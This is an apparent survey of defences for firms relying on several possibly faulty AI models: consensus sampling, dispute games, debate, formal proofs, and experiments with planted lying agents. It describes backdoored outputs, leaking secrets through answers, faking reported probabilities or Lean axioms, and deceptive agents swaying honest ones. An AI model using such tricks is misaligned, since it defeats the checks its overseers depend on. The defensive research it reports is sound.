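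## What do refusals to answer and outside checks make possible?

The majority limit applies to a company that sees only its reporters' statements and has to reach a verdict every time. If the company can sometimes go without an answer, or can check a small part of the matter itself, it may need only a minority of honest reporters, and for some questions it needs none.

### Consensus sampling

Suppose the company asks several AI models to write the payments change instead of judging an existing one. A faulty model could hide a backdoor in its version. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from earlier proofs that no inspector, human or AI, can reliably find every such backdoor by reading the code. Its method instead compares how likely each model is to write the same text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying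 the probabilities of the chosen words gives the probability of the whole text. The company can use this to calculate how likely the other models were to write exactly what one model wrote. If only one model would write a particular backdoor, that model gives it a high probability and the rest give it a tiny one.

The company has n models and chooses a number s, which is how many of them it hopes are safe. It also sets a limit R on the number of attempts. The method then works like this:

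1. The company picks one of the n models at random and has it write an answer, y.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the n models would write y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all n.
4. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

In the following example, A and B are safe, C always writes a backdoor, and s = 2:

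| Answer | A | B | C | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound version 1 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 36.7% | 68% |
| Sound version 2 | 39.9% | 49.9% | 0% | 19.95% | 29.9% | 67% |
| Backdoor | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 33.4% | 0.3% |

The backdoor comes up in about a third of rounds, but the company rejects it 99.7% of the time.

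### Why the risk stays low

A model's risk is its probability of producing an answer from some set U of unsafe answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of the whole method is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models:

1. Let a(y) be the average of all n probabilities for y, and let m(y) be the average of the s smallest. A round draws y with probability a(y) and then accepts it with probability m(y)/a(y), so it outputs y with probability m(y).
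2. There are at most R rounds, so the method outputs y with a probability of at most R × m(y).
3. The s smallest numbers cannot have a higher average than the numbers from any other choice of s models. In particular, m(y) is no higher than the average probability that the s safest models give to y.
4. Adding this up over every answer in U gives a total risk of at most R times the average risk of those s models.

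The company does not have to know which models are safe or which answers are unsafe, because the procedure uses neither fact. If the s safest models have an average risk of one in a million and R = 100, the procedure's risk is at most one in 10,000.

The chance of abstaining depends on how much the models overlap. Let Z be the sum of m(y) over all possible answers, which is the chance that a single round ends in acceptance. The company abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. With R = 100, it abstains about 0.6% of the time if Z = 0.05 and about 90% of the time if Z = 0.001. A larger R produces more answers but weakens the bound on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve either the abstention rate or the risk without worsening the other, if risk is measured against the worst possible choice of s models.

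Because the bound multiplies the safe models' risk, it is most useful against deliberate sabotage, which a safe model would almost never produce by accident. It is much less useful against honest mistakes. If safe models write a subtle flaw into 20% of their answers, the bound reaches 100% at R = 5. And if all the models make the same mistake, the method will repeat it, as a vote would.

The company, or someone it trusts, also has to calculate the probabilities. Suppose C writes its backdoor every time but reports that it had only a 0.1% chance of doing so. All three numbers for the backdoor would then be 0.1%, and the company would accept the backdoor whenever C's turn came up. Calculating the probabilities requires a copy of each model, as does re-running the models to verify their output.

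### Safety with one safe model, answers with a majority

The proof works for any s, including s = 1. When s = 1, the company divides the smallest probability by the average, and the risk is at most R times that of the safest model, so the guarantee holds even if four of the five models are faulty.

The company may never get an answer, though, because a faulty model can give probability zero to everything that the other models might write. The lowest probability for each of those answers is then zero, so the company rejects them all. It will also reject the faulty model's own answers if no other model would have written them.

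To be sure of getting answers, the company needs a safe majority. If there are at least s faulty models, they can supply all s of the smallest numbers and make every one of them zero. If there are fewer than s, at least one of the smallest numbers must come from a safe model. Let Δ be the overlap of the safe models, found by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives to each answer and adding these up. Kalai and colleagues prove that with a safe majority, the chance of abstaining is at most

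(1 − Δ/s)ᴿ.

For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 20%, this is 0.9ᴿ, or about 35% after 10 rounds and 0.5% after 50. A majority is therefore required again, but a company that lacks one gets no answer instead of a backdoor.

The method also limits how much a faulty model can use its answers to leak a secret, such as a customer's card number. Kalai and colleagues show that the faulty models have no more influence than someone who looks at R answers from the safe models and publishes one or none of them. A choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 6.7 bits for R = 100. A 20-digit number takes 67 bits, so the faulty models would need at least 11 answers to leak it. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a company that used the method every day could leak the number within a couple of weeks.

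### How much real models overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, while choosing a source at random would have done so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

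These conditions were easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the faulty source did not imitate them. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 12%.

Different language models may overlap very little, especially in long answers. Suppose one model picks the first of two equally good wordings 90% of the time, and another picks the second 90% of the time. Their overlap is 20%. Over ten such independent choices, it falls to about 0.2%. A real model's choices are less independent, since a model that starts with one style of punctuation usually keeps to it. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) that found very little overlap even between models trained by the same method.

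Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained two copies of a Qwen model to end every response with a joke. They also trained one copy to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". They wanted consensus sampling to keep the joke and drop the prefixes. With s = 1, it abstained on all 64 requests because neither model would ever have written the other's opening word.

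Their own method checks for agreement at each word instead of over the whole response. It keeps only the probability that both models share, rescales this to total 100%, and picks the next word from the result. It kept the joke in 305 of 320 responses and produced no prefixes. However, the rescaling can raise the risk a little at every word, and these increases multiply over a long response, so the bound of R times the safe models' risk no longer applies.

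Narang and colleagues also relaxed the rule so that a word needed support from only three of the four models. When one of the four had learned bad medical advice, 1 of 80 responses contained such advice. The count rose to 13 with two such models and 36 with three. A stricter rule changed the original model's behaviour only where all four models agreed on the direction of the change. Under that rule, at most four responses contained bad advice in each case.

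Getting enough overlap is much easier when answers are short. If the models only have to answer "safe" or "unsafe", they overlap exactly as much as they agree. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model, which they assume is too weak to hide anything, write the answer using short hints from larger models. Nobody has yet shown that this produces enough overlap for code.

### Removing the option to abstain

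In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025), Cui, Fu and colleagues proposed a version that always answers. It runs the same R rounds but records the answers it rejects. If every round fails, it shortlists the answers that came closest to acceptance. With f faulty models among n, it then scores each shortlisted answer by adding up the f highest probabilities the models gave it, and returns the answer with the highest score.

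The new bound on risk is

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this last resort produces an unsafe answer. Cui and colleagues treat the second part as negligible, because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is reasonable only if R is much larger than 1/Z. With Z = 0.001 and R = 100, the second part is 90% of ρ. To bring it below one in 10,000 whatever ρ is, R would have to be about 9,200, and the first part would then be nearly 1% even for models with a risk of one in a million.

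Their experiments used simulated faulty models, and they counted an answer as safe if it came from a safe model. The new method gave many more safe answers than consensus sampling, but it also gave about twice as many answers from faulty models:

| | Consensus sampling | Method that always answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty minority** | | |
| Answer from a safe model | 20% | 83% |
| Answer from a faulty model | 8% | 17% |
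| No answer | 72% | 0% |
| **Faulty models collude** | | |
| Answer from a safe model | 1% | 68% |
| Answer from a faulty model | 16% | 32% |
| No answer | 83% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues describe this as an improvement in safety, but it would probably reduce safety for a company that can keep its old payments program for another week. Faulty models can also exploit the scoring rule. If all f of them give their own answer a probability of 100%, that answer gets the highest possible score and wins if it reaches the shortlist.

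A company that cannot calculate probabilities needs some other signal for when to abstain. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies panels of AI models that discuss medical questions until they agree and are then shown evidence against their answer. Wrong panels changed their answers in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases, and correct panels in 3.3% to 5.5%. A changed answer is therefore a good reason for doubt, but a company that abstained only in those cases would still accept roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong answers.

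### A short list of stories

The company could settle a few questions itself instead of abstaining. A check record that doesn't identify the faulty reporters may still narrow the possibilities to a short list, and the company can then use a little outside evidence to choose among them.

Suppose that everyone checks everyone, reliable reporters are never wrong, and at least a fraction α of the reporters are reliable. A story is any set of reporters, at least that large, who could be the reliable ones. The members of a story must all have approved of one another and accused everyone else. Each member's verdicts therefore determine the whole story, so two different stories cannot share a member. Since each story contains at least a fraction α of the reporters, there are at most 1/α stories.

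With a reliable majority there is only one story, which is the majority limit again. If exactly half are reliable, there can be two, as in the four-member record where either A and B or C and D were faulty. If only 20 of 100 reporters are reliable, there can be up to five. The company could choose one reporter from each story and investigate that reporter's claim about the payments change. Coding theorists call this approach list decoding. When a message has too many errors for the receiver to recover it with certainty, the receiver produces a short list that must include the original.

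Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar extend the idea to reporters that make mistakes and see only a few items each. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, n raters judge the quality of n items, and a manager wants to find the best ones, which make up a fraction β of the total. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, while the rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. With 99% probability, the manager can choose a set of items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible set. Leaving out constant factors, this takes

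- 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater, and
- log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) ratings from the manager.

Neither number depends on n, but the raters' work grows quickly as reliable raters become rarer. If α falls from 50% to 10%, each rater has to judge 125 times as many items. Halving ε multiplies the raters' work by 16 and the manager's by slightly more than four.

The manager's ratings are essential if reliable raters may be in the minority. As in the two-halves argument, a faulty group as large as the reliable one could look just like it, in this case by copying its ratings but shuffling which items they apply to.

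An example shows why so few checks are enough. Suppose 100 reporters have judged thousands of changes and split into five groups of 20, each with a different account of which changes are sound. One account is right, and each of the others is wrong about at least 10% of the changes. The company has experts establish the truth about randomly chosen changes. A false account passes 57 such checks with a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25%, so the chance that any of the four passes is under 1%. With ten accounts instead of five, 65 checks would be enough.

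The full method is harder because two raters who each see only a few items will rarely have judged the same one, so the manager cannot sort them into groups by comparing their ratings directly. Steinhardt and colleagues instead treat the ratings as a large table with most of its entries missing. Reliable raters would all fill in nearly identical rows, so the program searches for a completed table that fits the known ratings and has as few different row patterns as possible. It also limits each rater to a fixed number of recommendations, because a spammer could otherwise gain influence by giving top marks to half the items.

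The company's experts might need weeks to examine one change thoroughly, so they could never examine thousands, but they could perhaps examine 57. They should choose the changes at random after all the reporters have answered, so that faulty reporters cannot prepare for the check. The reliable reporters' mistakes must also be independent, but AI systems' mistakes often aren't.

Even so, this method guarantees only the average quality of many items. If a false account differed from the truth on one change in a thousand, the company would need about 6,000 checks to rule out four such accounts. A reporter that lied only about the payments change would almost certainly go undetected.

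### Settling a dispute by checking one step

If the dispute is about the result of a computation, the company can often settle it by checking a single step. Suppose it runs the new payments program on last year's transactions to see whether the accounts still balance. This takes a billion steps, which the company leaves to its reporters. A reports that the accounts balance, and D reports that they don't. The company then acts as a referee:

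1. It asks both reporters for the state of the computation halfway through, meaning everything in the program's memory at that moment.
2. If they give the same state, the dispute must have started in the second half. If they give different states, it started in the first half.
3. The company asks about the middle of that half, and continues in the same way.
4. After about 30 questions it reaches a single step where A and D agree on the state before the step but not on the state after it.
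5. It carries out that step itself, and whoever gave the wrong result loses.

An honest reporter that has run the program correctly can't lose a dispute, because it gives the true state every time. With five reporters, the company can settle the disagreements one at a time and remove each loser. This takes at most four disputes, or about 120 questions. The remaining answer is correct as long as at least one of the five is honest and has made no mistakes.

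The state may be far too large to send 30 times, so the reporters send a hash of it, the same kind of short fingerprint that signed logs use. They build the hash so that they can later reveal the few pieces of memory used in the disputed step and prove that these belong to the state they committed to. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum worked out a practical version in 2011 for customers who rent computing power from several providers and trust none of them. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, settles disputes in a similar way.

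This doesn't contradict the majority limit, because the company doesn't rely on reports alone. It also checks one step itself, and the questions ensure that the whole dispute depends on that step. But it only learns what the program does with last year's transactions. A backdoor that opens on a particular date next year would not affect any of those billion steps. A reporter that doesn't answer in time also has to lose the dispute, because otherwise a faulty one could stay silent to avoid revealing its false step.

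### Debate between AI systems

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the same idea to arguments. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human who could not settle the question alone decides which one wins. Suppose A claims that the payments change is safe because each of its 40 parts handles money correctly. D picks the part it thinks is faulty, and A has to defend that part with more detailed claims. D then picks one of those claims to dispute. After a few rounds they are arguing about a single line of code, which an engineer can check.

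Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory computers need to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one expert's answer can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two experts debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

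The result depends on several assumptions:

- The judge decides the last, smallest claim correctly.
- The question can be broken down into claims of that size.
- At least one debater wants to win with the truth, and the two don't collude.
- An honest debater can find the weak point in a false argument.

The last assumption is the main way debate differs from a dispute over a computation, where an honest reporter has worked out every step and knows where its opponent's version departs from its own. In a debate, a dishonest debater may build a long argument with a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people.

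Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have since designed debates in which honesty takes less work. In a 2023 version, an honest debater can win with modest computation even against an opponent with vastly more, provided that some argument for the truth consists of steps a human could judge. A 2025 version deals with obfuscated arguments by having one debater estimate how likely each of the other's claims is to be true. It requires that the final answer not depend on tiny changes in these estimates.

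Kalai and colleagues raise a different objection, to the second assumption. It is unclear how anyone would break a claim such as "this image contains no secret message" into parts that a judge could check.

Experiments have produced encouraging results under favourable conditions. In the first, by Irving and colleagues, a program tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story the judges had not read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program verified the quotations, so each debate included something the judge could rely on.

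Debate is less clearly useful when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones on a wide range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when only the debaters could see the relevant text, but that comparison gave mixed results on other tasks. The company's engineers may be closer to the mixed cases, because they can read the payments code. A and D also can't debate a flaw that both overlook.

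### Proofs that a program can check

If the company can state what it wants as a mathematical theorem, it doesn't need any of the five reporters to be honest. It asks any one of them to write a proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the ones before it. A faulty reporter can refuse to write a proof, but it can't get an invalid one accepted unless the kernel has a flaw.

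Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing suits language models unusually well because if a model invents a step that makes no sense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. He would rather have AI-written code proved correct than reviewed by a human.

The obstacle used to be the amount of expert work required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false, including some that had gone unnoticed for years.

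The theorems came from fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Such a test can miss an input that would cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes for 239 of these tests. They show that the tested program would finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

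AI systems now write proofs that are too long for any human to read, but nobody has to read them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to examine and trust, or about one for every 250 lines of proof.

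### What the company still has to trust

The lines that people have to trust give the theorem its meaning by describing the property the program should have and how the processor that runs it behaves. An Ethereum Foundation review of Lean proofs about SP1, a system that certifies that programs ran correctly, shows how much people may have to trust. The proofs rely on Lean's kernel being sound, on a tool having converted the system into Lean faithfully, and on people having translated the official description of the processor without mistakes. They also rely on certain parts of the system, including its memory, working as intended.

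A dishonest reporter could exploit such assumptions. Lean accepts any statement declared as an axiom, so a reporter could declare a false one and derive anything from it. It could also define a familiar term in an unfamiliar way, so that what it proves is trivial. Both tricks are easy to guard against if someone looks for them. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program compared the statement with the one in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics that many people had examined.

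The payments change has no such public statement to compare with. The company could ask for a proof that the new program never crashes, but a program that never crashes could still send money to the wrong account. It could also ask for a proof that total payments out equal total payments in, but a program that swapped two customers' payments would meet that requirement too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is choosing the right specification and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the payments example supports their claim.

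If the company's engineers can't write the specification, they might ask the five reporters to write it. A reporter protecting a backdoor would then leave out the requirement that the backdoor violates. The others could point out the omission. An engineer could understand that complaint much more easily than a claim about thousands of lines of code, because a missing requirement is usually simple to state once someone has thought of it. One honest reporter might therefore be enough, if it notices what is missing.

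## What happens when groups of language models contain faulty members?

A lone honest reporter helps only if it notices the problem and the others don't persuade it to change its view. Researchers have planted faulty agents in groups of language models to test how the models behave.

### Agreeing on a number

In the simplest test, a group of agents must settle on a number when no number is correct and the honest agents have no reason to prefer one to another. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran this test in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, giving each honest agent a random starting number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group reaches valid consensus if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one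 of them started with it.

Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs reached valid consensus. The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, small models from 2025 with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

A few lines of ordinary code would succeed every time in this version of the game, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. The models had no such rule and had to improvise. Telling Qwen3-14B that some agents might be malicious lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% of runs, although every agent was honest in both cases.

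Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the success rate, mostly because the groups failed to settle on any number. They rarely settled on a bad one. If the faulty agents never vote to stop, a group with four of them needs all eight honest votes, so one honest agent that doesn't vote to stop can keep the game going until time runs out.

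The theorems do not explain these stalemates. Groups with up to three faulty agents had at least 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of faulty agents. That is enough for agreement even when faulty agents can send different messages to different members, and the faulty agents here had to send everyone the same message. But the theorem guarantees only that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, not that language models will find it.

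In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) supplied part of a procedure. Their 15 honest agents played a similar game and ran on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model from 2024. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate seven faulty ones, but with only two faulty agents, the groups agreed in one to seven runs out of ten, depending on the batch.

Anand and Pappas then used ordinary code to delete the f highest and f lowest proposals before each agent saw them, and agreement rose to almost 100%. This filter kept working with more than seven faulty agents, because the attackers pushed towards 0 or 50 and the filter removes extreme numbers. Attackers who proposed more plausible numbers could get past it. When no agent was faulty, the filter raised agreement from six runs out of ten to all ten. The company could therefore leave the agreement procedure to ordinary software and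 use its AI systems only to judge the code.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report a far better result. Their groups of seven reached the right answer with six malicious members, well beyond what the theorems allow. The method gives more weight to confident agents:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one version, the agent states its own confidence. In the other, a probe (a small program trained to read the model's internal activity) estimates how likely the answer is to be right.
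2. Each agent compares its score with those of the agents it can communicate with, and adopts the answer of one that is more confident.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only if there is a tie.

A single confident agent can overrule six others. In a group of seven agents that could all communicate with each other, only one was right at the start. When a probe measured the agents' confidence, all seven were right at the end on all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions. When the agents reported their own confidence instead, the group was right on nine of the maths questions but only three of the safety questions.

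However, the six "malicious" agents were weaker models (GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama 3 8B) answering as well as they could, so these groups had no faulty members in the sense used here. The honest agent was GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B. All of these models are now old.

Many of the "malicious" agents gave correct answers. In the maths test with self-reported confidence, 70% of the seven agents' first answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six "malicious" agents would have been right 65% of the time, so a simple majority vote might also have done well. Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten questions in each set because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones tended to get them wrong.

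The majority limit also assumes that whoever reads the reports has no other evidence. Here, any agent could work through a maths question itself and recognise a good solution. The probe provided further evidence because it used the agents' internal states instead of their reports. Zheng and colleagues had trained it on answers they had already marked right or wrong, and it classified about 85% of new maths answers correctly. A company could not train such a probe on flaws that nobody can recognise.

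### Attackers that claim to be certain

An attacker can make self-reported confidence unreliable by always claiming to be certain. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this on groups of four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one attacker. The attacker gave answers from a weak model and reported a confidence of 1.0.

On problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, the strong agents were right 78% of the time before they communicated. After they used the confidence-weighted method with everyone connected, they were right 0% of the time, because the one attacker among the seven agents had converted all of them. Faking a probe's reading would be harder, but a probe requires access to every agent's internals.

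Lee and colleagues propose that each agent instead score the answers it receives:

1. Each agent answers the question and rates its own answer.
2. It rates the other agents' answers, ignoring what they claim about themselves.
3. Among the answers that it rates below its own, it discards up to f of the worst.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the group repeats the process for six rounds.

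With this method, the majority of honest agents was right on 76.7% of problems in the same AIME test. Lee and colleagues also tried a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on problems from HMMT, a university-run mathematics tournament. Four honest copies faced three attackers, the smallest majority that satisfies the majority limit. The honest majority was right on 93.3% of problems, versus 10.0% with the confidence-weighted method.

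But the four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every problem before they communicated, so a simple majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by at least four votes to three. Discussion could only lower accuracy, and the new method limited that loss. With seven agents, the method also takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

The method works only if honest agents can tell good answers from bad ones. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give the right answer a low score and discard it. They also tested only one kind of attack. An attacker that wrote a persuasive false argument might get higher scores than one that repeated a weak model's mistakes.

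### Scoring answers with a panel

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a scheme called DecentLLMs, in which some agents write answers and others, the evaluators, rate each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. Each evaluator's five ratings for an answer form a point in five-dimensional space. The program finds the geometric median, the location with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points, and uses it as the answer's combined score. The geometric median is much less sensitive to outliers than an average, which one extreme rating can shift a long way.

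Jo and Park used one question to test how well the scheme resists faulty evaluators. Eight honest evaluators, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated ten answers. They then added faulty evaluators that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. A correct answer won with up to six faulty evaluators, but with seven the bad answer won, even though the honest evaluators were still a majority.

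This probably happened because the honest evaluators disagreed with one another. Their total scores for one wrong answer ranged from 17 to 94 out of 100. Seven identical ratings all pull the median towards the same point, while eight scattered ratings partly cancel out. This problem doesn't arise under the majority limit's assumption that reliable members never make mistakes.

The attack was also crude, because the faulty answers contained advertisements and altered numbers that made them easy to mark down. On 100 exam questions, Jo and Park's scheme was right 71% of the time, compared with their estimates of 64% and 50% for two voting schemes. They did not run the voting schemes, but assumed that voters would accept an answer ranked about a third or half of the way down the list.

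### Answers that honest agents cannot check

A group is more vulnerable when the agent that makes the final decision cannot see the evidence. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a "mixture of agents", in which three models answer a question, three more improve on their answers, and a seventh writes the final response. The models were 2024 versions of Llama 3.1, Mixtral and WizardLM.

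In one task, the group answered multiple-choice questions about a long passage. Each of the first six agents saw only part of the passage, and the seventh saw none of it. With honest advisers, the seventh agent was right 92.8% of the time. When one adviser argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that the seventh agent scored alone. In similar tests, removing the deceptive adviser raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though the group also lost that adviser's part of the passage.

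The other task was to answer ordinary users' questions, and an AI judge compared the responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of comparisons by itself and 49.2% as the final agent in an honest mixture. One deceptive adviser reduced its win rate to 37.9%, eliminating the benefit of using seven models.

Wolf and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by sorting the last three advisers' responses into two groups of similar texts and discarding the smaller group. This raised accuracy on the reading task from 44% to 82% and the win rate on users' questions to 50.2%. The defence relies on an honest majority, because if two of those three advisers gave the same deceptive response, it would discard the honest one.

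Another experiment suggests that honest agents can outnumber a liar by nine to one and still give way. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, such as who wrote a particular novel. The agents had to rely on memory, and nobody asked them to check each other. One or three of them kept repeating the same false answer. After each round, the researchers also asked each honest agent for its answer in private. The following table shows the averages for six models from 2025 and 2026:

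| Liars among ten agents | Honest agents that privately gave the false answer at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 3 | 60.5% |

Adding more honest agents helped little. On a matched set of questions, one lying agent converted 45.6% of honest agents when it faced them one at a time and 39.3% when it faced nine together, a difference that could be due to chance.

The false answer misled honest agents more often than the public discussion showed. With three liars, honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents that still had the right answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. In a check record, each failure to reject the claim would appear as a missing accusation, and even one missing accusation can let a faulty reporter go undetected.

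Honest agents resisted faulty agents much better in *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for debates between AI agents. Three of the five agents argued for the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have been wrong on every question. But the group's final answer changed from right to wrong on only 28.30% of the questions it had answered correctly without the attack, and only 3.26% of honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it.

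The main reason is probably that another model made the decision after reading all five agents' answers and reasoning, instead of the agents voting. It could therefore reject a weak argument even when three agents supported it. The agents could also look up documents, unlike those that had to answer from memory. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### How much the attacker's skill matters

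Most of these attackers were ordinary models that the researchers had told to lie. A model trained to mislead can do more harm. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that one such attacker among four agents reduced the accuracy of debates from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 43%. The honest agents were copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Training them to keep their original answers under attack largely removed the effect. Experiments that use only simple attackers may therefore make a group look safer than it is.

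A mix of honest models may also help. In every setting tested in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), including an honest agent from a different model family reduced the harm an attacker did. This fits the evidence that copies of one model share most of their mistakes.

Recent models can still fail against a colleague that is merely careless. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, gave 13 models 1,000 tasks in which a main agent had to collect facts from several others. In one version, a colleague first sent information about the wrong place, period or measurement, but would correct it if the main agent asked. In the others, the colleague left out a detail or missed the first request. These are the results for five of the models:

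| Main agent | Reliable colleagues | Wrong information | Missing detail | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 performed almost equally well when their colleagues were reliable, but very differently when one colleague sent wrong information. In more than half of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol never asked for a correction. It had kept nearly all of its correct answers against three attackers in the maths tournament, where it could solve the problems itself. A model's skill at a task therefore does not reliably predict how well it will check other models' reports.

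### Naming the faulty agent

Few of these experiments tested whether the group could identify its faulty members. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) came closest in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*. They had four copies of GPT-5.4 mini cook soup together in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, and secretly instructed one of them to misbehave about 30% of the time. It might say it would do one job and then do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients in inconvenient places.

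At least one teammate directed a complaint at the faulty player in 88% to 97% of games, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Complaining is easier than identification as used here, because the team did not have to agree on a culprit. The players could also watch their teammates' actions, whereas the company has only its reporters' statements.

Naming the faulty player did not always help the team. A complaint was more useful if it also explained what had gone wrong, for example that a particular pot already had its tomatoes. Teams made such complaints in 61% of games with a player that broke its promises, but in only 31% of games with a player that misplaced ingredients, the most damaging behaviour.

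Heo and colleagues also tried telling the agents to work out who was causing any problem. This helped teams with the most damaging kind of faulty player, but it reduced the output of teams with no faulty player by 37.5%. The warnings in the number game also hurt groups with no faulty members.

Skilled attackers are harder to spot. Ju and colleagues had an AI monitor look for the attacker in their debates. It flagged the trained attacker in 13% of debates, compared with 59% for the earlier attack.

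### The experiments compared

The experiments differ too much to compare their success rates directly. None combines the conditions behind the majority limit, in which half or more of the members coordinate the best possible lie and an outsider must identify the liars from the members' reports alone.

| Experiment | Models | Could honest agents check the answer? | Attacker | Share faulty | What it measured |
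|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B (small, 2025) | No right answer to check | Told to disrupt, unable to equivocate | None to 4 of 12 | Agreement |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama 3.2 3B (small, 2024) | No right answer to check | Weak: proposes extreme numbers | From none to more than a third | Agreement |
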